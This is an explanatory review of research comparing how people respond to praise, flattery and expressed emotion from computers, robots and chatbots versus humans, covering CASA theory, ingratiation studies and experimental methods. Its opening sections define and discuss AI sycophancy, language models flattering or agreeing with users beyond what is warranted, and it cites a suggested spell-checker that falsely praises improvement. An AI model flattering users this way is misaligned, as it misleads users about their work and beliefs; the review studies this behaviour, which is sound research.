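# How people respond to flattery and expressed emotion from AI systems compared with humans

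## What is being compared and how experiments compare it

When people praise someone, agree with them, offer sympathy or say what they feel, they affect that person's mood, beliefs and behaviour. Chatbots and other AI systems now make the same kinds of statements to very large numbers of users. Psychologists, communication scholars and computer scientists study how people respond to such statements from a machine, and whether they respond differently when the statements come from a human. The research began with desktop computers in the early 1990s and has since moved on to robots, virtual characters and language models.

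Suppose a reader warms to a message that a friend might send after a hard conversation, "That was brave of you, and I am so sorry it hurt," and then learns that a language model wrote it. The disclosure changes neither the words nor whether the act was brave, which depends on what the reader did. But "I am so sorry" describes the speaker, and the reader may doubt that a language model is ever sorry. The reader may also wonder what the message was for. Because one disclosure can change several things at once, it helps to consider the parts of the message separately first.

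### What a message like this contains

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise from an AI as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performance or products. "That was brave of you" is praise by this definition, but "I understand why you feel that way" is not, because it validates an emotion without evaluating the user. Agreement endorses a claim or a decision, as in "you were right to tell her", and does not have to include praise. A model can also praise users without agreeing with them, for example by calling their question brilliant while telling them they are wrong.

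Sympathy expresses concern for someone's trouble. It overlaps with empathy, which has a cognitive side (understanding what another person feels) and an affective side (feeling it with them). A self-reported feeling is a speaker's claim about its own state, such as "your letter moved me". "I am so sorry it hurt" is hard to classify because it is a conventional expression of sympathy that, read literally, also reports a feeling.

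Flattery is praise that is insincere, exaggerated or given regardless of merit. Research on human flattery usually adds a motive. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, a review of that literature, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe flattery as strategic praise that secures some benefit for the flatterer. Ingratiation is the broader category of behaviour meant to make another person like you, including conspicuous agreement and favours. Du, Xie and colleagues argue that an AI system has no such self-interest and that its flattery comes from training data and optimisation. If they are right, a definition based on motive would exclude almost all machine flattery, so the definition has to depend on merit instead. Listeners can still guess at a motive, such as the company's, and this is called motive inference. Perceived authenticity is the impression that an expression is honest and meant.

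Whether praise is merited is at least partly measurable. Vennemeyer and colleagues score the praise in a reply, P, estimate the praise that the situation warrants, W, and define the excess as max(0, P − W). Warranted praise rises as the quality of the contribution exceeds the ability expected of that person, then levels off. "Great work!" for a simple sum is warranted for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. People recognise excessive praise but disagree about where it begins. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers agreed with each other at 0.74 and two veteran schoolteachers at 0.58. Agreement between the teachers and the researchers averaged only 0.45.

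Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces how the term's meaning has changed, from Cotra's 2021 description of people who will do anything to make you happy in the short term, through observations that language models repeat a user's preferred answer, to a popular definition by Sharma and colleagues, responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) has the strictest definition. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false and the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally, which rules out errors that come from ignorance. This check can't be applied to a response like "you were right to leave him", and *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) instead treats validation as a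 matter of degree, harmless unless excessive. Two papers on "the effect of sycophancy" may therefore report the effects of quite different AI behaviors.

### Why a machine's words might work at all

The best-known theory, computers are social actors (CASA), holds that people apply social rules to computers even though they know these are machines. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford published its founding experiment in 1994. A computer tutored participants, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated the tutor on that same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave kinder ratings, much as people do when a teacher asks them for feedback directly. The program had no face or voice and never called itself "I". *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) had already reported that computer-literate people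 judged a computer's praise of another computer as friendlier and more valid than its praise of itself. Fogg and Nass soon extended the approach to flattery of the user.

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, drew on thirty-five studies to argue that everyone responds this way automatically, even while thinking it unreasonable. They proposed that the response evolved because, for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, described the process as mindless rule-following, in which a social cue triggers a familiar script and the person follows it without considering what they know about the machine.

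The rival explanation is anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human traits, feelings or intentions to the computer and respond to those. Reeves and Nass rejected it because they took anthropomorphism to be a sincere but mistaken belief, which their participants did not hold. But a person can attribute human qualities without noticing. In *Anthropomorphism of computers*, Kim and Sundar (2012) varied the human-like agent and the interactivity of a health website and found evidence of this mindless anthropomorphism.

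Neither account fits all the evidence. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, point to participants who laughed when a robot greeted them, which is not a mindless response. They also cite an experiment in which cartoon characters made a computer more attractive and trustworthy but did not make its flattery more effective, although anthropomorphism predicts that they would. They propose that rich cues, such as a face and a human voice, trigger mindless responses, while sparse cues leave room for deliberate ones. They add that the theory would not be refuted if people treated machines differently from humans, since people also treat strangers differently from friends. This allows the theory to fit more results but makes it much harder to test.

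The founding result has also failed to replicate. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people. The original averages were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Heyselaar found 5.7 on both. She interprets the effect as a response to new technology that wears off. The original experiment, with ten people per condition, may instead have overstated the effect or found one by chance, and a replication thirty years later cannot separate these explanations. Heyselaar also notes that people today may assume the two computers share data, and so be polite to both.

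Whether CASA holds for chatbots is still an open question. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects it to, because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than desktop computers did. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) objects that the old experiments mostly involved single sessions with fixed-rule machines, so they could not show how people respond to a personalised system that remembers them. The strong form of CASA, in which people respond to social cues and ignore what they know about the source, predicts that telling people a machine wrote a message should change their response little.

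People's responses may also depend on what they believe about the machine's mind. Mind perception is how far people credit an entity with mental capacities, and Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, found that it has two dimensions. In 2,399 completed surveys, respondents compared thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on a range of mental capacities. The ratings fell into experience (hunger, fear, pain, joy and others), which accounted for 88% of the variance, and agency (self-control, planning, thought and others), which accounted for 8%. Despite agency's small share, judgements of who deserves punishment followed it, while reluctance to harm a character followed experience.

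Recognising emotions fell under agency. A reader could therefore grant that a chatbot has understood the hurt and still deny that it is sorry.

### How experiments separate words from source

A source label is what experimenters tell participants, truthfully or not, about who wrote a message. In a label experiment, everyone reads the same words and only the label differs, so any difference in response is a label effect. *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) describes an early example. All participants had an identical interaction, but the experimenters told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people at a computer are responding to an unseen programmer, this label should make no difference. The same design can test whether sympathy loses value once readers think an AI wrote it. The design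 depends on participants believing the label, and it cannot show whether real AI systems write better or worse messages than people.

Researchers compare real human output with real AI output. If they hide who wrote each text, a difference in ratings comes from the text itself, such as its length, its warmth, or how closely it follows what the person said. If they show the true labels, both the text and the label contribute, and researchers can't separate the two effects unless they also show each text under the other label.

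The human and machine conditions can differ in other ways as well. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with a human or with a machine that performed the task equally well. People liked the machines less by about half a standard deviation where the two partners looked different, but by only 0.06 where their appearances matched. Ratings of rapport, empathy and similar qualities strongly favoured humans in the five studies where people imagined the encounter from a written scenario, but the gap disappeared in live interactions. The studies being compared also differ in other ways, but these results are a good reason to ask what else changed along with the source.

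A third approach has no human comparison and instead varies how flattering an AI is. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that affirmed users' views with a neutral one, and in two of its studies also with one that challenged them, giving every version the same instructions on tone and style. Without the neutral version, a difference in how people responded to the affirming and challenging AIs could mean that affirmation pleases people or only that challenge annoys them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used four personas: one that judged claims on their merits and held its ground, one that was supportive with some room for independent feedback, one that gave way under pushback, and an ordinary assistant. Such experiments show the effects of flattery from an AI, but not whether the same flattery from a person would have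 a larger effect.

### A worked example

Answering that last question requires an experiment that varies both the source label and the flattery. The invented ratings below show how much participants in such an experiment liked the writer of the feedback, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Invented ratings | Plain feedback | Flattering feedback | Gain from flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
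| AI label | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

In this made-up example, flattering feedback averages 5.1 across the two labels and plain feedback averages 4.2, so the main effect of flattery is 0.9 points. The human label averages 5.0 and the AI label 4.3, so the main effect of source is 0.7 points. Flattery adds 1.2 points under the human label and 0.6 under the AI label, so it works from both sources but half as well from the AI. The interaction is the difference between those two gains, 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 points.

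Papers often report the same thing as a regression:

rating = 4.4 − 0.4 × AI + 1.2 × flattery − 0.6 × (AI × flattery)

"AI" and "flattery" are coded 1 when present and 0 when absent. Each coefficient is in scale points, so 1.2 means slightly more than one step on the 7-point scale. The −0.4 is the effect of the AI label on plain feedback only. For flattering feedback, the label lowers the score by a full point. Coding the conditions as −0.5 and +0.5 instead makes the first two coefficients equal the main effects, so a reader has to check the coding before comparing papers.

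Cohen's d makes results from different scales comparable by dividing the difference between two means by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings typically vary. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points, flattery has a d of 1.0 under the human label and 0.5 under the AI label. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At a d of 0.5, the average person in the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group. Meta-analyses often use Hedges' g, which corrects d for small samples and is nearly the same number.

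Suppose the invented study had 50 people in each of its four cells. The gain from flattery is statistically significant under both labels, but the interaction is not, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 1.27. The data are therefore consistent with no difference between the two gains, and also with a difference about twice as large as the 0.6 points in the table. This does not show that flattery works equally well from humans and AI, and in this sample the gain under one label was half the gain under the other. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.6-point interaction would take about 126 people per cell, or about 500 in total.

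Heyselaar's replication has the same limit, though it made a simpler comparison. Her d was −0.03, and the group sizes imply an interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.3. That excludes an effect close to the original, which works out at a d of about 1.6, but it doesn't exclude a small amount of politeness to computers.

Showing that two sources have equal effects takes a different kind of evidence. Researchers can set in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the whole interval around the estimated difference lies within that limit in both directions. Or they can compute a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are with and without a difference. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between human and machine partners in either of two kinds of trust. For behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty, the data were about 13 times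 as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. For self-reported trust, the figure was just under 3, so modestly lower trust in machines remains quite possible.

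## Why flattery works between people

Social psychologists have studied flattery between people since 1964, when Edward E. Jones published *Ingratiation*, the book that defined the subject. Jones described four tactics of ingratiation: praising people, agreeing with them, presenting oneself well and doing favours. *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior* (2026) still lists the same four, and adds that ingratiation need not involve deceit.

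Whether an act is ingratiating depends on its motive. The psychologist Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if you plan to borrow the friend's car. People often can't tell whether they are ingratiating themselves or just helping. Jones thought that the flatterer and the target frequently collude without knowing it, because the flatterer wants something, the target enjoys the compliment, and neither has much reason to look closely at the motive.

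*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled the research and found that ingratiation has a small positive effect on ratings of a person's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much others like that person. The effects varied with the tactic, its transparency, whether the target was a superior, a peer or a subordinate, and whether the judge was the target or an onlooker. A later meta-analysis by Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) examined work outcomes such as interview and performance ratings. Ingratiation correlated with these outcomes at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies, or very roughly a d of 0.7 and 0.4.

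A small experiment by Godfrey, Jones and Lord (1986) shows the split between liking and respect. Fifty pairs of students who did not know each other talked for twenty minutes, then talked again a week later. Before the second conversation, the researchers privately told one student in each pair to try either to be liked or to seem competent. When students tried to be liked, their partners' ratings of their likeability rose from 6.55 to 7.35 out of 10, but ratings of their competence barely changed. When students tried to seem competent, their competence ratings rose very little and their likeability ratings fell from 5.85 to 5.15.

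Compliments can also increase tips. Seiter (2007) had two waitresses compliment some couples, but not others, on their choice of dish. Across 94 couples, the tip averaged 18.9% of the bill with the compliment and 16.4% without it, a difference of about a dollar on a forty-dollar meal. The waitresses knew which tables they were complimenting, so they may have been warmer to those customers in other ways.

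### The flatterer's dilemma

People have the most reason to flatter those who control something they want. The flatterer's dilemma is that the more someone stands to gain from praise, the more suspect the praise becomes. An employee, for example, gains most from complimenting the boss in the week before promotions, when the boss has the best reason to doubt the compliment.

Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018), in *Poisoned Praise*, tested whether people with power are more likely to discount praise. They told 121 students that they would work with a partner as boss, subordinate or equal. A boss controlled the raffle money and research credits. Each student wrote about which of three animals they resembled, and the partner, really a computer program, praised the essay and said it wanted to be close to them. The students then rated possible reasons for the praise, including external ones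 ("S/he wants me to like her/him") and internal ones, such as their own creative ability. Bosses discounted the praise more than both other groups, as measured by their ratings of external reasons minus their ratings of internal ones. The students' assigned roles accounted for 13% of the variation in this score.

This fits the dilemma, but some of the effect may come from powerful people taking less notice of what anyone tells them. When Kunstman and colleagues added neutral feedback in a second experiment, people in power tended to discount feedback in general. However, discounting was associated with a worse opinion of the partner only when the feedback was praise, as we would expect if people suspected a motive behind it.

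Onlookers can judge a flatterer much more harshly than the person being flattered does. *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) reports five experiments in which people strongly disliked someone who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. Pleasant behaviour towards superiors was enough to make participants suspicious, and unpleasant behaviour towards subordinates confirmed their suspicion.

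An obvious motive doesn't always spoil flattery, though. In *To flatter the jury*, mock jurors watched a defence attorney's closing argument with no, low, moderate or high ingratiation. As ingratiation increased, the attorney seemed more likeable, trustworthy and credible, and only ratings of confidence fell. Perhaps jurors already know what a defence attorney wants from them, so they learn nothing new about the person from the flattery, as they would from a colleague's sudden warmth.

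### Why the target is easier to please than the bystander

People who receive a compliment usually think better of the speaker than people who overhear it. Jones, Stires and colleagues (1968) compared the two groups in *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders*, as did Vonk (2002) in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*. Her title attributes the difference to vanity. People want to believe good things about themselves, and the easiest way to believe a compliment is to believe that the speaker meant it. In their review, *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) write that bystanders more readily suspect a cynical motive because they get no such benefit. They add that targets feel obliged to return liking and favours, and that praise seldom surprises people who already think well of themselves.

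The target of flattery is sometimes right to interpret it generously, because people like to give good news even when they have little to gain from it. *Enhancing Others Through Information Selection* (Shen, Earl and Albarracin, 2025) studied one form of this in seven experiments. The 3,117 participants told other people whether a test those people had taken was valid. Someone with a bad score would presumably rather hear that the test was invalid.

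Besides vanity, there are two main explanations for why flattery works. One is that people in the middle of a conversation may have too little attention to spare for working out why the other person is being so nice. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti measured how closely 63 students examined a speech by a candidate in a university election. The candidate praised students of the reader's own department, students of another department, or nobody. Flattered readers rated the candidate higher than the control group did, but they didn't list more thoughts about the speech or a larger share of favourable ones, and they were no less suspicious of the candidate. This counts against the attention explanation for people quietly reading a text, but it doesn't show what happens when someone has to think of a reply.

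The other rival explanation is that a compliment puts the target in a better mood, which might improve their view of whoever is nearby. Matovic and Forgas, in *Mood effects on ingratiation*, found that a mildly bad mood made people ingratiate more, and that readers responded better to the messages they wrote. But those results concern the flatterer's mood, and leave open whether a better mood explains why targets judge more kindly than bystanders do.

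The gap is also less dependable than the vanity account suggests. When Cavazza and Guidetti repeated their study with a politician who addressed either students or farmers, flattery improved his ratings among students whichever group he praised. They suggest that someone who speaks well of others comes across as kind. Bystanders who do react badly may not be detecting insincerity. In Chan and Sengupta's *Observing flattery*, the compliment appeared sincere, but the researchers argue that onlookers still compare themselves with the person who receives it. HKUST (2016), the Hong Kong university where they did the work, describes experiments in which shoppers reacted negatively out of envy when they saw a salesperson compliment another shopper's dress sense. A bystander's rating is therefore not a neutral measure of a compliment's merit.

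Rewarding a flatterer can also hurt the target's reputation among bystanders. Across studies with 4,612 participants in total, Rogers and colleagues found that people who saw a leader grant favours to a flatterer often thought the leader naive, and they rated that leader as less competent.

### Compliments that people see through

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested whether suspicion protects people from flattery. Participants read a leaflet from a fictional new department store. It praised their excellent taste in clothes, although the store had never dealt with them. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery meant to sell clothes.

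Chan and Sengupta distinguished people's immediate reaction (the implicit attitude) from the attitude they hold after thinking has corrected it (the explicit attitude). To measure the implicit attitude, they gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others took as long as they liked. The hurried group was far more favourable, even about the store's sincerity. In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that had not flattered them. HKUST (2010) reports that 54% of those who chose at once took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later.

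Chan and Sengupta explain this by proposing that the first reaction persists alongside the correction, which is harder to recall after a few days. Bad news about the store, such as high prices or a narrow range of clothes, lowered people's considered judgement of it but not their immediate one.

They then tested the vanity explanation directly. Some participants wrote about a trait they valued in themselves before reading the leaflet, and the flattery had less effect on their implicit attitude. The effect was stronger for participants who wrote about something they wanted to change in themselves. These results fit the idea that flattery fills a need to feel good about oneself, and they are hard to explain if the leaflet merely distracted people. They also give reason to doubt that mood explains the whole effect, as does the three-day delay, since any lift from a shop leaflet should have faded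 by then. But a good mood on first reading could have left a lasting impression of the store, so the experiments don't rule out that explanation.

These results have limits. One of the studies had only 55 students, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, and picking a coupon costs nothing. Hurried answers are also an indirect measure of an attitude that people supposedly can't observe in themselves. The delayed coupon choice may have a more ordinary explanation, that people remember a store pleasantly and forget why they distrusted it. Under either explanation, spotting the flattery at the time was not enough to stop it from working later.

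### Agreement as a form of flattery

Jones counted agreement as ingratiation because people tend to like those who share their beliefs and values. Agreement is also harder to see through than praise, because someone who says "I think so too" may simply think so. Praise comes more naturally from a superior, since it would be presumptuous for a subordinate to openly evaluate the boss. Agreement suits subordinates well because it doesn't require them to judge anyone.

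Constant agreement reveals the tactic, so Jones advised flatterers to disagree about trivial things and save agreement for matters on which the target wants support. JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, still gives much the same account. Agreement is even more flattering when the speaker starts with a different opinion, because the target infers that the speaker valued their view enough to change position.

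People who believe that someone sincerely agrees with them get two rewards. One is evidence that they are right, because another person considered the question and reached the same answer. The other is evidence that this person takes them seriously. Insincere agreement provides neither kind of evidence, but people still feel rewarded in both ways until they notice the insincerity.

### When flattery fails

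Reviewing research on salespeople, Cavazza and Guidetti report that suspicion of an ulterior motive can weaken the persuasive effect of a compliment or even reverse it. Flatterers commonly avoid this suspicion by praising the target's associates instead, as *Indirect ingratiation* describes.

People may doubt praise even when the person giving it stands to gain no money or promotion. Kunstman and colleagues draw on attributional ambiguity theory, which psychologists developed to explain how people from stigmatised groups interpret feedback. A Black student who receives glowing comments from a white evaluator may wonder whether the evaluator is trying not to look prejudiced. The praise may even be kindly meant, but the student still can't tell whether the essay was good. Praise is not useful as information about the work if the evaluator would have given it anyway for another reason.

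Praise is also less effective when it conflicts with what people already know. Jones thought compliments worked best on qualities that people hoped they had but weren't sure of. A flatterer could gain credibility by first admitting a weakness that the target knew about. *Sincere praise and flattery* (Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2023) examined praise that ignored performance. Thirty-four students searched for a letter T among Ls in a brain scanner while a cartoon face commented on each attempt. One face called quick answers excellent and pointed out slow ones. Another gave slow answers the same compliment as quick ones. The students had learned during practice which face did which. The right nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, responded more strongly to the honest face, although about half of its compliments came with a criticism. Brain activity is only a rough guide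 to what people enjoy, but the result suggests that they value praise more when they could have failed to earn it.

It is less clear how people with low self-esteem respond to flattery. If people accept flattery partly because it matches their good opinion of themselves, those with a poor opinion of themselves should find it less believable. Yet Chan and Sengupta's participants responded more warmly to the leaflet, at least implicitly, after a writing exercise that had them dwell on a fault. These could both be true if self-doubt makes people want praise more and believe it less. Such an exercise also lowers self-esteem only briefly, so people who have thought badly of themselves for years may react differently.

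### A speaker who wants nothing

If people object to flattery mainly because it is self-interested, praise from a speaker who has, or seems to have, nothing to gain should be more effective than the same words from a subordinate or a salesperson. Such a speaker doesn't face the flatterer's dilemma. The prediction reverses if people infer a motive in an AI system or the company behind it.

Attributional ambiguity theory gives less reason to expect flattery to work. If a speaker praises everybody, out of politeness or because it was built to, listeners can explain the praise without assuming their work is good. They should then discount the praise as evidence of quality, but they have no reason to dislike the speaker as they would someone with an ulterior motive.

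The effect of flattery also depends on why the speaker wants nothing. A stranger on a train who admires your drawing wants nothing from you but can still like you, and you can like the stranger back. If listeners believe that a speaker has no wants or preferences, they have no liking to return, so the part of flattery's effect that depends on reciprocated liking should shrink. For the same reason, listeners should no longer be charmed when such a speaker comes to share their opinion.

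Flattery can appeal to vanity even when its source has no feelings about the person being flattered. Chan and Sengupta's leaflet left readers with a favourable impression that outlasted their scepticism. If the same process applies to a speaker that wants nothing, we can expect people to call its compliments empty but be drawn to it anyway, particularly when they feel bad about themselves. Du and colleagues point out that an AI usually flatters its user in private, so there are no bystanders to become envious or suspicious, and the user doesn't risk looking naive to others.

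## Praise and flattery delivered by a machine

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), a study by two Stanford researchers, tested whether flattery works when it comes from a desktop computer, which has nothing to gain by it. In the study, 41 students played a guessing game with a computer. *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004) describes the procedure in detail. In each of twelve rounds, a student silently chose an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed the animal, usually incorrectly. It then asked the student to type in a question that would help it identify that animal next time, and responded to the suggestion.

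One group got no evaluation of their suggestions, only an invitation to begin the next round. The other two groups got compliments. The experimenters repeatedly told the "sincere praise" group that the feedback came from comparing their input with that of hundreds of other players. They told the "flattery" group that the feedback was random and unrelated to what they typed. Afterwards, everyone rated on 10-point scales how well various adjectives described their feelings, the interaction and the computer.

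Compared with the group that got no compliments, the flattered students were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and thought more highly of the computer. They also felt more powerful and were more willing to keep working with it. The students who believed the praise was sincere responded in much the same way.

Fogg and Nass concluded that a computer's flattery can have the same general effects as a person's. But no human flattered anyone in their experiment. They compared their results with earlier psychological research that used different tasks and compliments, so they could show that the effects go in the same direction but not that they are equally large. The similar responses to sincere praise and flattery are also weak evidence that the two have the same effect, because with about fourteen people in each group, the experiment would probably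 have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

A random compliment also lacks the motive that makes human flattery suspect. The students knew the praise was baseless, but they had no reason to think the computer had anything to gain. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to undeserved praise, but not the flatterer's dilemma.

Reeves and Nass described a version of the study in which the computer criticised some players. According to Chiasson's summary, players dismissed the criticism if they had been told it was random, but felt worse about themselves and the computer if they thought they had earned it. Knowing that the feedback was random therefore protected people from criticism but did not stop them from enjoying praise. This counts against the idea that people follow social rules mindlessly, because baseless criticism should then have hurt too. The vanity explanation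 fits better, since people discounted random feedback only when doing so spared their feelings.

Nass later saw commercial uses for the result. In an interview for Marketplace's *Minding your p’s and q’s with your laptop* (2010), he imagined a spelling checker that tells users their spelling is improving, whether or not it is. He said people like such a computer more, think it has caught more errors and are willing to pay more for it.

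### Being liked and being obeyed

Later experimenters asked whether people also do what a flattering computer suggests. Miura and Nittono's *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection* describes a quiz experiment, published by Lee in 2008, in which an on-screen character sometimes complimented players and sometimes hinted that their answer was wrong. Flattery made players like and trust the computer more, whether the character was male or female, but it did not make them more likely to change their answers at the computer's suggestion.

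Lee published two more papers on flattering computers in 2010. In one, people liked the flattering computer more even when they were not distracted, though they doubted its claims. The doubt disappeared when they were busy with something else, so doubting a compliment apparently takes attention.

In the other paper, *The more humanlike, the better* (2010), people played a trivia game with a computer that used either synthetic speech or a recorded human voice. The human voice did not strengthen the effect of flattery, but it did make people rate the computer more highly and follow its suggestions more often, though only if they were less analytical or relied more on intuition. A human voice can also evoke gender stereotypes. In one of the early tutoring experiments that Chiasson summarises, praise from a male-voiced computer influenced people more than praise from a female-voiced one.

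Miura and Nittono, at Hiroshima University, ran two experiments and found that flattery did not make a computer more likeable. In the first, 72 students answered 25 two-choice trivia questions. On 18 of them, the computer told the students whether they were right and added a compliment, a criticism or nothing. On the other seven, it suggested that they had chosen the wrong answer and should think again. Flattered students changed their answers 1.2 times on average, compared with 2.1 times for students who received no comments. This difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that flattery increases compliance. The flattered students did not like the computer more, and they rated it lower on traits such as responsibility and good sense. Some found the compliments irritating or hard to believe, and Miura and Nittono suspected that students had taken them as sarcasm.

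The second experiment used simpler compliments and the animal game, and students were again told that the feedback was random. The analysis excluded ten of the 60 participants because their answers were extreme.

| Average rating or number | Mostly compliments | Mostly criticism | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmness (3–12) | 8.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Liking for the computer (1–7) | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
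| Extra animals the student agreed to enter data for | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Compliments made students calmer but did not make them like the computer any more than silence did, while criticism lowered their liking by almost a point. The differences in how much extra work students agreed to do were not statistically significant. The effect on calmness needs to be replicated, because calmness was one of more than a dozen outcomes and the effect had not appeared in the first experiment.

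A computer's help may change behaviour more than its compliments do. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), Fogg and Nass found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They also worked longer and did better work. A favour can be ingratiating, like praise, but it is also of practical use to the user. The earlier help may also have shown people that the computer was good at its job, so gratitude may not fully explain the results.

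Praise may even worsen performance on a task. In *The Negative Effects of Praise and Flattery in Games* (2015), 42 people played a casual video game, half of them with an added computer voice that praised and flattered them. The praised players scored lower than the others and rated the game no better. The other half heard only the original game sounds, so the voice may have distracted players regardless of what it said.

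Chiasson gave children a similar guessing game and found little evidence that praise affected them. The children responded positively with or without praise, so their ratings may have had little room to rise.

Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise*, found that people who received written criticism from a computer reported more motivation, remembered more and thought the computer more intelligent. Together with the Hiroshima results, this suggests a trade-off between a computer being liked and being respected, much like the one the students faced in Godfrey, Jones and Lord's conversations.

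Better evidence now suggests that undeserved praise from a machine can be pleasant but works less well than earned praise. The students whose brains Fujiwara and colleagues scanned also rated the cartoon faces that had commented on their performance. The honest face, whose praise depended on performance, made them happier than the flattering one and they liked it more, but they still rated the flattering face above a control. Each student rated all the faces, which makes differences easier to detect than comparing separate groups of fourteen. The preference for the honest face was weaker among students who scored higher on a measure of praise-seeking (correlation of −0.42).

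### Whether people get used to it

Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004) used the animal game to test whether experience with computers affects how people respond to flattery from them. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) reports that experienced users tended to believe the compliments, felt better after them and judged the computer's performance more favourably, while inexperienced users did not show this pattern. Miura and Nittono add that even the experienced users did not like the computer more. In an informal survey by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, most computer users expected the opposite result, believing that experienced people would be less likely to treat computers socially.

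In their own experiment with 60 students, Johnson and Gardner found that a social response can be unfriendly. Experienced students who had a computer on their team rated its information as worse and followed its advice less than experienced students on all-human teams did. Inexperienced students did not react to having a computer on their team. The researchers compare the experienced students' reaction to the way groups turn on a member who lets them down.

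The 2004 result is hard to reconcile with Heyselaar's view that social responses to a technology fade as its novelty does. If that view is right, experienced users should be the least susceptible to flattery. The two findings may involve different kinds of experience. Heyselaar points out that in the early 1990s even daily users mostly wrote documents and e-mails, so a computer that evaluated them was still a novelty. Someone could have used computers for years by 2004 without often receiving a compliment from one.

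Users' ages also complicate the novelty explanation. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers socially but older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still do. Both groups now have the same familiar machines, so the age of the technology can't be the only cause. People who first used computers when the technology was new may have kept the habits they formed then. Age itself could also matter, for example if older people are more polite in general.

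Even when the theory was newer, people did not treat computers and humans alike in conversation. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had 130 students discuss desert survival with a scripted partner, described as either a computer program or a student next door. The script's replies did not depend on the description. Students who believed they were talking to another student made an average of 11.9 remarks that concerned the relationship, compared with 2.8 among those who believed they were talking to a program. These remarks included compliments, agreement, personal disclosures and, in a few cases, hostility. The description did not affect how expert students considered their partner.

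More recently, *One size fits all* found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans in a task designed to measure small kindnesses. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposed revision of CASA, in which people with enough experience develop separate social scripts for machines. They would still respond socially to a chatbot's compliment, but according to what they have learned to expect from chatbots.

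These findings mostly concern how people treat machines, and the effect of flattery may hold even if the politeness effect does not. Being polite to a computer makes sense only if it could take offence, but users can enjoy its compliments simply because they want to hear them. The flattery in Chan and Sengupta's shop leaflet worked on readers who had no reason to treat the leaflet as a social being. Heyselaar notes that CASA covers many social responses besides politeness, and suggests repeating the other original experiments.

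### Why a robot may flatter better than a person

The 1997 experiment had no human flatterer. *Machine talk* (Chai, Li and Huang, 2026) reports five studies comparing how consumers respond to flattery and praise from service robots and from human staff in shops. Consumers were more receptive to flattery from robots but preferred praise from humans. A general preference for either humans or machines would not produce this reversal.

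Chai and colleagues explain this by the motives people infer. They found that consumers see human flattery as egoistic and human praise as altruistic, but see no motive behind a robot's remarks. If a shop assistant tells a customer she has flawless taste because she has picked up one scarf, she is likely to think he wants a sale and discount the compliment. If he says instead that she has matched the colours well, and she has, she may think he is being kind and value the remark more. Consumers don't suspect a robot of self-interest when it flatters them, but they also don't credit it with kindness when its praise is deserved.

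A made-up example shows how this produces the reversal. Suppose either remark would be worth 5 points if nobody thought about motives, and that suspecting selfishness subtracts a point while inferring kindness adds one. The assistant's flattery is then worth 4 and his praise 6, while both of the robot's remarks stay at 5. The example also shows why the gap between praise and flattery should be smaller for a machine. This could partly explain why Fogg and Nass's students responded so similarly to the two.

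However, a speaker's motives can't fully explain how people respond to praise. The students in Fujiwara and colleagues' study preferred the honest cartoon face to the flattering one, although neither face had anything to gain. Praise that depends on performance gives people useful information about how they are doing, even if the speaker has no intentions.

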